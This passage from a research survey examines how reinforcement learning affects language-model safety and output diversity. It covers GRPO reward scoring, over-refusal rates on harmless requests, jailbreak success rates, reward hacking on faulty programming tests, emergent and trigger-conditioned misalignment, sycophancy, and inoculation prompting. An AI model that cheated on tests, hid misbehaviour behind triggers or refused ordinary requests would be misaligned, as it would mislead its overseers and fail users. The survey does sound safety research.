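| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | over 99.9% |

If every prompt in a batch has the same 0.001 probability of producing a particular answer on each rollout, that answer is unlikely to appear in a single group of eight rollouts, but more likely than not to appear in a batch of 1,000.

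The second step also holds, at least for some ways of widening the samples. Hajra and colleagues found on four sets of harmful requests that the chance of an unsafe answer rose with both the number and the diversity of the samples. Cho and colleagues saw no increase in harmfulness at a higher temperature, but the two results are compatible because Hajra and colleagues counted a failure if any of many answers was unsafe. If a higher temperature doubled ρ, the chance that a single answer is unsafe, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average answer would look just as safe, but the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 64 would rise from 6% to 12%.

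Not all variety has this effect. For example, there is no obvious reason why a template that asks for a diagram instead of algebra would make a weapon recipe more likely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scored the reasoning and final answers of reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models rarely explored unsafe ideas by themselves. When their reasoning did become harmful, the final answer also tended to be more harmful, so the models did not usually explore a bad idea and then reject it.

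The third step does not hold in general, because GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average. Whether an unsafe answer is reinforced therefore depends on how the reward function scores it.

### What the reward does with a rare unsafe answer

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in seven of eight rollouts and complies in one. The table shows how four possible rewards would score the unsafe answer. Advantages are given before division by the standard deviation.

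| Reward | Each refusal | Unsafe answer | Advantage of the unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Helpfulness only (invented scores) | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.53 |
| Safety × diversity, as in DARLING | 0.14 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Safety + 2 × novelty bonus | 1.29 | 2 | +0.63 |

With the safety reward, wider sampling makes the model safer. If it raises the probability of an unsafe answer from 0.1% to 1%, the share of eight-answer groups with at least one unsafe answer rises from 0.8% to 8%. Each of these groups trains the model away from complying, whereas a group of eight refusals provides no training signal.

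Hajra and colleagues provide some evidence for this benefit. They used unsafe answers as negative examples in further safety training. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 24% of the time when these examples were diverse, and 36% when they came from ordinary sampling. Models seem to learn more from varied failures than from repeats of the same one.

With the helpfulness reward, the same unsafe answer gets a positive advantage, so the erosion argument holds. Researchers at Microsoft have shown that rewarding harmful answers in reinforcement learning quickly removes a model's refusals.

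Rewards for diversity are less predictable. DARLING multiplies diversity by quality, so an unsafe answer with a quality of zero still scores lower than the refusals, but training pushes the model away from it only a seventh as strongly. The last row of the table adds a bonus like that of Tuyls and colleagues, which is about 0.14 for each of seven identical answers and 1 for the one that differs. Once the weight on this bonus exceeds about 1.2, the unsafe answer scores higher than the refusals.

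A reward for whole sets could have the same effect. Under the polychromic objective, four identical refusals score 0 because their diversity is zero, while three refusals and one unsafe answer score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If these are the only two sets, every answer in the second one gets an advantage of +0.19, including the unsafe answer. The published tests of these methods used everyday requests, mathematics and small simulated worlds. These calculations show why applying the same formulas unchanged to harmful requests would be risky.

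Errors in a safety reward matter more when the scores are graded than when they are binary. Suppose a model samples seven refusals and one unsafe answer. If a classifier that labels answers only as safe or unsafe mistakes the unsafe answer for a safe one, all eight score 1 and training favors none of them. A graded reward model could give the refusals 0.90 and the unsafe answer 0.95 because it is smoothly written, and training would then reinforce the unsafe answer.

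Training on mathematics can weaken refusals through the shared weights described in the previous section, even if the model never samples an unsafe answer. The sampling effects above don't explain this, because a batch of mathematics questions contains no harmful requests.

The erosion argument does apply to cheating on the training tasks, because training reinforces a successful cheat whenever most honest attempts fail. Whether a cheat learned under one system prompt also appears under others is a separate question.

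### When every rollout is unsafe

Safety training has the opposite problem when safe answers are rare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on harmful prompts, with a reward that only distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. Half of the groups of eight sampled answers contained only unsafe answers, so every advantage in those groups was zero. On difficult prompts, the models kept giving unsafe answers at a high rate, and these answers became more varied in meaning during training.

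Their first theorem gives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If each of G independent answers is safe with probability p, this chance is

P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of eight responses includes both refusals and compliance is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 0.8% at p = 0.999 or p = 0.001. A group without both gives GRPO no training signal. That does little harm at p = 0.999, because the model already refuses almost every time. At p = 0.001, the model almost always complies, and a group without a refusal doesn't push it towards refusing.

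The second theorem describes what happens to the policy when the reward provides no signal. It considers an objective with two other terms, a KL penalty of weight λ_KL and an entropy bonus of weight λ_H. The theorem assumes that all the answers within reach of training are unsafe, that they all earn the same reward, and that the reference model gives each of them some probability. Within this set of answers, the best policy is

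π*(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Z, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If both weights are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, which brings the probabilities closer together. Entropy never falls as α decreases from 1, because the derivative of entropy with respect to α is −α times the variance of log π_ref, and a variance cannot be negative.

Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5 and the formula takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. For three kinds of unsafe answer, this could give:

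| Kind of unsafe answer | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 9% | 22% |
| C | 1% | 7% |

The effective number of kinds rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but all of them are still unsafe. Only the ratio of the KL weight to the entropy weight matters. With DeepSeek-R1's KL weight of 0.001 and an entropy bonus of 0.01, α would be about 0.09, and the three shares would be close to equal (40%, 33% and 27%). A small entropy bonus can therefore have a large effect at the optimum if the KL penalty is even smaller.

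The result depends heavily on the assumption that sampling won't produce a safe answer. If C were a refusal, the refusal rate would rise from 1% to 7% under the same formula. The chance of at least one refusal in a group of eight would rise from 8% to 46%, and GRPO could then reinforce it. An entropy bonus could thus help a model that occasionally refuses, but not one that almost never does. Chen and colleagues also note that the bonus does not inherently favor unsafe answers.

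Their experiments do not show that the entropy bonus made the unsafe answers more diverse, because they include no run without it. A weight of 1 is also far above the 0.01 to 0.05 that Wang and colleagues tried in mathematics training, where a weight of 0.05 reduced accuracy.

### Giving the model a safe answer to learn from

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Beacon, which is unrelated to the image-reasoning method of the same name. It makes four changes to GRPO:

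- It pairs the rollout with the highest advantage in each group with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps, or six rollouts out of eight.
- For each harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, including the reasoning. This works even if all eight rollouts are unsafe.
- It scores answers to harmful prompts only on safety. For harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, so a needless refusal cannot score well on safety alone.
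- It adds a KL penalty towards the original model on harmless prompts only.

The table gives the average safety error in percent. This error combines the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak with the rate of needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. ThinkSafe is an SFT method that supplied Beacon's training data and safe reference answers.

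| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 6.3 |

Beacon had the lowest error for every model. Training with Beacon also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. GRPO made the smallest Qwen model worse on average, entirely because the model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%. GRPO greatly reduced harmful answers from the last model in the table, but made it refuse 26% of the harmless XSTest requests. With Beacon, it refused 0.4%.

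Other tests also supported the result. Four kinds of automated attack succeeded against Beacon's model 1.3% of the time on average, about 10 percentage points lower than against GRPO's. When Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation of Qwen3-8B, Beacon's average error was 2.1% with GPT-6 and 1.9% with human raters.

For the Qwen models, much of the improvement probably comes from the safe answers, since imitating them with ThinkSafe already reduced the error to about 5%. Three methods that only repair the missing advantages produced errors of 16.1–16.5% on Qwen3-8B, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. When every answer in a group is unsafe, an artificial signal may make some of them less likely, but it gives the model no example of a safe answer.

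The results of the ablation, which removes parts of the method, are less clear. Adding safe references to the filtering step raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, and Chen and colleagues credit the references for this gain. But a version without the references, which kept the new rewards and the KL penalty on harmless prompts, also reached 50%. Removing the filtering step raised the reported safety error from 1.9% to 5.4%, while removing the references raised it to 4.7%.

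These ablation figures may not all use the same definition of error. One version refused 14.4% of the harmless requests, which alone would make its average error across the four tests at least 3.6%, but its listed error is 2.4%.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports a related failure in Qwen2.5 base models trained to refuse harmful requests. Methods that relied only on the model's own samples performed poorly, GRPO worst of all, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Adding existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced the problem, and for the 7-billion-parameter model the combination often outperformed training on the pairs alone. Sampling seems to work better for safety when the model also trains on examples of preferred answers.

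### Preserving variety before safety training

A developer can also make sure that the model is able to produce safe answers before reinforcement learning begins. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) present TARS, a method that starts with deliberately light SFT. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 3,600 reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated for 1,000 harmful prompts. The examples did not all have to be safe, because they were meant to teach the model to consider a request before answering.

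GRPO then trained the model on 2,000 other prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. It used a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate helpfulness reward for harmless ones. Some harmless prompts sounded dangerous, so the model had to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

The ablation compared this light SFT (three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00003) with a heavier version (six passes at 0.0001). The heavier version taught the model strong safety reasoning, but the model's answers were less varied. After the same reinforcement learning, this model also had a worse trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, especially on harmless prompts, where the more varied model could sample helpful answers to reinforce.

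This is evidence that variety at the start can improve later safety training, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the heavier SFT also moved the model further from its original weights and gave it more chances to memorise the examples. The benefit on harmless prompts suggests that variety helped the model avoid needless refusals, which is different from helping it recognise harm.

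Another TARS experiment shows how safety training can remove variety. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward, the reward soon approached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse by default, even when a request was harmless or ambiguous. Every rollout then received nearly the same high reward, so training could not correct the default refusals. Mixing in harmless prompts restored longer reasoning.

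In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800 direct harmful requests, which it already refused, and about 800 reworded ones, which it answered. Complying scored 0, and refusing scored between 0.55 and 1, depending on the quality of the refusal. The researchers report almost no learning signal from either set, because most groups contained only refusals or only compliant answers.

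The model could learn nothing from groups in which every answer complied, since all the scores were 0. Groups of refusals could still have different scores for quality, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences into substantial advantages. But the model could learn from these groups only how to write better refusals, not when to refuse.

Even so, refusals of the reworded requests rose from 0% to 48% after GRPO. A few refusals probably appeared among the rollouts, although the initial test had found none. Each would have received a large positive advantage, so in this case training would have reinforced a rare answer that was safe.

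Markasserithodi and colleagues then used wider sampling to find more safe answers. They sampled the partly trained model at a temperature of 1.5 and used the best refusals of the reworded requests for SFT. Another model wrote refusals for requests where this search found none. The SFT data also included harmless requests with helpful answers.

The average StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful a harmful answer is, fell by 43% across five kinds of attack absent from training. The model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests. However, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. The model also became slightly more vulnerable to one set of requests translated into less common languages.

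Variety in the harmful prompts mattered too. The reworded requests came from an attacking model that had discovered its own strategies during training. An otherwise identical defender trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not generalise to the five unseen kinds of attack. This result concerns the variety of prompts, which a developer can increase without making the answers to each prompt more varied.

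### Should safe behaviour be uniform?

Researchers disagree about whether safety requires uniform answers. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Instincts* that mathematics benefits from new solutions, while safety benefits from reinforcing what a model already knows about harmful content. They tested four models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts and found lower token entropy in safe refusals than in harmful answers. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, entropy averaged 0.48 in refusals and 1.16 in harmful answers, or about 1.6 and 3.2 effective choices per token.

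They then used GRPO on 15,000 prompts without safety labels to reward answers with low entropy, the opposite of an entropy bonus. Across 20 kinds of jailbreak, the Llama model's success rate in resisting them rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. DPO raised it to 98.2% but reduced the model's score on a test of everyday requests from 50.0 to 31.7. With the entropy reward, that score was 51.9, and the scores on mathematics and code did not fall either.

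This reward can provide a signal even if all eight answers are refusals, because their entropies usually differ. But it doesn't measure safety independently and relies on the model's most confident answers being safe. In the all-unsafe groups that Chen and colleagues observed, it would reinforce the most confident unsafe answer. The main comparison also doesn't test for needless refusals, a serious gap for a method that rewards confident refusals.

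Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the purpose of an answer. Safety requires a model to behave consistently, even when a user rephrases a harmful request or presents it as fiction. Creative writing benefits from different ideas, and fair representation requires that characters not all have the same background. One question can involve several purposes. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should never suggest a dangerous dose, but the person may benefit from hearing about several treatments.

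Dhingra also points out that safety training can reduce variety where nobody wanted it to. One of the studies she cites found that reward models penalise African American English. A model trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid the dialect even in harmless answers.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that uniformity is itself a safety problem. When a model repeats the most common patterns in its training data, it can erase minorities and narrow the ideas that people encounter. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse and, when the prompt did not specify otherwise, usually made the nurse a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Rios-Sialer also argues that giving up diversity does not guarantee safety, since narrow training can make even aligned models misbehave broadly. He hypothesizes that such training activates common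 patterns of harm learned from human text, but the nurse experiment does not test this.

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of safety and of uniformity. A model can uniformly refuse to help build a bomb and still vary the reasons it gives or the alternatives it suggests. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with explanations and stock refusals, described in the previous section, suggest that models can learn varied refusals. A model that always writes about the same kind of nurse has a social bias, but a developer cannot infer from this whether it will refuse to help build a bomb. The decision should be uniform for clearly harmful requests, but uniformly refusing ambiguous ones would fail many users who have good reasons to ask.

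Agents that use tools can also vary the actions they take. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent with several good ways to complete a task may cope better when a tool or interface changes. It also recommends safety constraints and checks on the varied behaviour. Without them, an agent might, for example, learn to free up disk space by deleting backups.

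### Regaining diversity while keeping refusals

Safety and diversity do not have to move in opposite directions. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, developed a form of preference training called REDIPO. It looks for valid answers in the base model that later training has made rare. The method works as follows for each open-ended prompt:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions.
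2. Have the instruct model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their content.
3. Remove unsafe answers and those that follow the instructions poorly.
4. Form pairs of answers with similar quality scores, and prefer the one that is less similar to the other answers.
5. Train the instruct model on these pairs with DPO.

The quality limit is meant to make the preference depend mainly on diversity. The table shows the average number of different answers among ten samples and the percentage of direct HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer.

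| Model | Different answers, before | Different answers, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.6 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 7.4 | 22.5 | 19.2 |

Diversity rose clearly in all three models. The drops in harmful answers are small enough to be chance, so the results suggest that REDIPO preserved safety rather than improved it. The base models produced 8.2–8.8 different answers but responded harmfully to 41–55% of the HarmBench requests. REDIPO therefore recovered much of the base models' variety without their high rate of harmful answers.

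A model can also become less safe as its outputs become less diverse. Ordinary DPO on the Llama model reduced the number of different answers from 5.2 to 3.7 and increased harmful answers from 22.5% to 36.7%.

Other ways of adding diversity can still damage safety. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 5,500 creative-writing prompts with REDIPO and with DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is unusual. DDPO produced more distinct answers than REDIPO (6.8 versus 5.9), but 29.6% of its answers on HarmBench were harmful, compared with 7.5% for REDIPO and 4.2% for the original model.

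DDPO also made the model much worse at following instructions and holding a conversation. Its training data was human-written stories, which differ more from the model's own style than REDIPO's rewritten answers do. The loss of safety may therefore be part of a general decline caused by the training data, rather than a direct result of the added diversity.

It is also unclear how much REDIPO's safety filter contributes, because Samuel and colleagues did not test a version without it. They did test versions without the quality filter, the quality limit on pairs, the rewriting step or the preference for diverse answers. They measured safety only on direct requests, so the results do not show how the more varied models would respond to jailbreaks.

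### Varied system prompts have not had a safety test

REDIPO changes the preferences a model learns, while PrAg-PO and similar methods change the prompts it sees during reinforcement learning. Studies of these prompt-varying methods have measured accuracy, but no published study appears to have tested whether varying system prompts during reasoning training affects the model's refusals afterwards.

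Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) come closest in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO, giving each question a system prompt with a randomly chosen persona but still basing the reward on the correct answer. They then tested the model on MATH500, a harder set of problems, under personas such as a mathematician or a kindergartener, and separately measured how well it stayed in character.

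| Training | MATH500, worst persona | MATH500, best persona | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 3.19 |
| RLVR without personas | 34.0 | 49.6 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with varied personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 3.41 |

Varied personas cut the gap between the best and worst accuracy from 15.6 points to 7.6. They also made the model better at playing a character, whereas ordinary RLVR made it slightly worse.

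Oh and colleagues explain the smaller gap with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If a persona gives the starting model an accuracy of μ, the optimal policy has an accuracy of

e^(1/β) · μ / (e^(1/β) · μ + 1 − μ)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, a persona at 20% rises to 40%, and one at 50% rises to 73%. The weaker persona's accuracy thus increases from 40% of the stronger one's to 55%. The explanation treats a persona as a change in the mix of styles the model uses, and training then favours styles that lead to correct answers.

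This mechanism does not protect safety, because training does not remove a reckless style that solves mathematics problems as well as a careful one. It could strengthen or weaken refusals. A model that behaves more consistently across personas might be harder to jailbreak with role-play, but one that stays in character more faithfully might be easier to jailbreak if the character is a criminal. Oh and colleagues' comparison covers mathematics and role-play, and Lu and colleagues evaluated PrAg-PO on mathematics. Cho and colleagues did measure harmful answers, but varied the template and temperature only after training.

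## Does behaviour learned under one system prompt stay with that prompt?

A habit that developers reward under one system prompt can also appear under others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, which let users choose a personality. The "Nerdy" personality added a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage this style. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and the models began to use them without the Nerdy prompt too.

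### From one personality to the others

OpenAI found the cause by comparing rollouts for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to rollouts that contained them. OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rollouts that score well mention a goblin. An algorithm like GRPO would reinforce the word along with the rest of the rollout.
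3. The word appears in more of the later rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the model even more likely to produce the word.

The habit could spread beyond the Nerdy prompt at two points in this loop. One was the second step, where the reward applied only under that prompt but the update changed weights that the model uses under every prompt. OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

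Reusing rollouts as SFT data may also spread a behaviour beyond the prompt it was learned under. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If those examples didn't include the Nerdy prompt, SFT taught the model to mention creatures without it, much like sampling under one prompt and updating the model under another. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

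While the Nerdy personality was available, it still produced 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions but only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If both rates doubled, the proportional rise would be equal, but Nerdy would gain about 78 new mentions for each one gained elsewhere over the same number of responses.

Lu and colleagues' explanation of PrAg-PO, which splits each update into a shared and a template-specific part, suggests a simple model of such habits. Let the logit of a behaviour under prompt k be

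s_k = b + c_k

where b applies under every prompt and c_k only under prompt k. Raising b multiplies the probability of a rare word by about the same factor everywhere. Raising c for the Nerdy prompt adds further growth under that prompt alone. Since OpenAI saw nearly equal growth, training seems to have changed mainly the general part. The remaining gap may largely reflect the Nerdy prompt itself, which asks for playful language.

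OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would show how many of the other mentions had a different cause. The company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

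### Asking for a behaviour to avoid learning it

Developers use inoculation prompting to try to keep an unwanted behaviour tied to its training prompt. They add an instruction to produce the behaviour, train the model on the same answers as before, and remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 with SFT on school mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model applied both habits to unrelated questions. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt that asked for capitals had the reverse effect.

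The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility towards humanity. Tan and colleagues used three datasets, containing insecure code, reward hacking and eccentric tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour when the prompt was removed.

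Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The two-part logit illustrates this. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time under ordinary prompts, and SFT continues until it does so 99% of the time under the training prompt. If b and c start to move from there in equal steps, the results are:

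| Training prompt | Under that prompt, before | Under that prompt, after | Under other prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| A request for the behaviour | 95% | 99% | 2% |

With the irrelevant sentence, the logit has to rise by 9.2, and half of that goes into the general part. With the request, it has to rise by only 1.7, so the general part hardly changes. Real models do not divide their learning so neatly, but the example shows how asking for a behaviour in the prompt can leave the model with little to learn from training.

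Two further experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a Qwen model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

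Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four SFT settings in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, a Qwen base model learned from programming answers that all passed the visible test without solving the problem. With inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than after ordinary training on the same data. With two of the four prompts, it also wrote more correct solutions than before training, probably because the faulty examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

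Wichers and colleagues also found that the prompts that most strongly produced the behaviour before training tended to work best as inoculation. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases they could measure. But in the Qwen experiment, the prompts worked even though none of them produced any cheating before training.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. A Gemma model learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right. The instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, while "respond as if" worked much less well. When a user is wrong, the model must also give the right answer, not just avoid agreeing, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

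It is also unclear why permission to misbehave should help. Wichers and colleagues' project began with the idea that a model which cheats on request is still following instructions. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the project, one of its members suggested instead that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training no longer pushes it towards a character that cheats.

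### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both papers used SFT, where the answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the added prompt also changes the rollouts and can make successful cheats more common, so the model may well learn to cheat during training. The aim of adding the prompt is therefore to keep the effects of that learning from spreading to other prompts.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning on the company's production tasks. Anthropic then began using such prompts to train Claude.

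In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning instead of adding a prompt during it. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating rollouts more positively.

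Jose and Stastny next used GRPO to train models on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, eight from simulated conversations and two from workplace scenarios in which the model could, for example, frame a colleague.

| Preparation | Result after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | Misalignment scores of 0.25–0.36 |
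| Inoculation prompt during GRPO | About as low as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Synthetic documents before GRPO | Misalignment scores of 0.37–0.55 |

The documents made the outcome worse. Every model trained on them scored higher than every model without preparation, although there were only four runs with documents and five without. Part of the difference was present before GRPO, because the documents alone had raised misalignment in one of the workplace scenarios.

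Documents could still influence what the model learned later. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, a model made this kind of moral judgement much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from human text.

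The experiments covered one model and one set of problems. Jose and Stastny also point out that Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning with the models they tested.

The prompt's wording may matter less in reinforcement learning than in SFT. Mallen observes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission worked well in Anthropic's experiments, whereas Wichers and colleagues got their best results with specific descriptions of the bad behaviour. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model samples its answers under the prompt, so the prompt has already made those answers more likely. An SFT dataset can contain bad behaviour that a general prompt would not have produced. General prompts can still work in SFT, as Tan and colleagues' "evil assistant" prompt did.

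### Misbehaviour behind triggers

An inoculated model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt and tested it under other system prompts. Even harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI, led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

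In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. The questions paired with those 90 answers shared an unusual format. When a test question used this format, models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the figure to 1% or less in seven of ten models.

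However, when Dubiński and colleagues restored the inoculation prompt, the models it had protected gave Hitler's name almost every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the name back. So could "When roleplaying, be funny!", although the rate varied from 0% in some models to 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt had fewer triggers, all very close to its own wording, so the side effects depend on which inoculation prompt is used.

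If the original prompt told a model to be evil, a model that misbehaves under it may just be following instructions. Misbehaviour is stronger evidence of a hidden problem when harmless prompts bring it back, or when it goes beyond what the original prompt asked for. In one experiment, the inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. After training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions when this prompt was present.

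This last experiment also tested whether training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. With the inoculation prompt present, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similar and opposite prompts. The same method substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not a Qwen model.

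Written reasoning also reduced the problem. After DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers, 18.4% of its own answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. The share was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. But it was also lower, at 6.3%, when Dubiński and colleagues generated the training answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the explanations cannot account for the whole improvement.

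Inoculation may have worked better at Anthropic because reinforcement learning normally trains on the model's own rollouts, often with reasoning. Cheating on programming tasks may also be less closely linked to general bad character than the other behaviours are. But Dubiński and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning experiments, and Anthropic's main result came from tests without the inoculation prompt. The two findings are compatible, because a method can greatly reduce misbehaviour in ordinary use while unusual triggers still produce some of it.

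### How much is simple dependence on the prompt?

Any fixed prompt can keep a behaviour from spreading, even if the prompt is unrelated to it. Riché and Warncke call this effect conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (February 2026). In the example with the two-part logit, a model trained with an irrelevant sentence shows the behaviour 99% of the time with that sentence and 50% of the time without it. A researcher who trained and tested one model under the same ordinary prompt would see 99%. If they compared that with the inoculated model's 2%, they would attribute a 97-point drop to inoculation, although about half of it comes from changing the prompt between training and testing.

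Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier experiments and added controls of this kind, such as an irrelevant system prompt stating that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most of the setups, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of the behaviour the model would otherwise have shown. In the experiment with insecure code, using different neutral system prompts in training and testing was enough to reduce misalignment. However, irrelevant prompts made the habits of answering in Spanish and in capitals spread slightly further.

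Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep. One model, trained on playful French answers with a prompt that asked for playfulness, lost much of its French along with its playfulness. When Riché and Warncke replaced the single prompt with thousands of rephrasings, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly. In several other setups, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted behaviour, and with insecure code it removed the protection against misalignment entirely.

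The two-part logit predicts part of this pattern. When thousands of prompts replace one, each prompt-specific part gets very little training, so nearly all the learning goes into b. Under new prompts, a wanted behaviour that the training prompts do not ask for would rise from 50% to 99%, while an unwanted one that they do ask for would rise only from 2% to 5%. Riché and Warncke observed larger rises, possibly because many rephrasings elicited the behaviour less strongly or taught the model something about their common meaning.

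The strongest version of this objection has good replies. Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, which worked much less well than requests for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues' placebo failed, and their inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. If the behaviour simply depended on the prompt, removing the prompt should have hidden the insecure code as well as the broader misalignment. One answer to this last point, suggested in the discussion of Riché and Warncke's post, is that a change of prompt may weaken indirect effects of training before it weakens what the model learns directly from the data.

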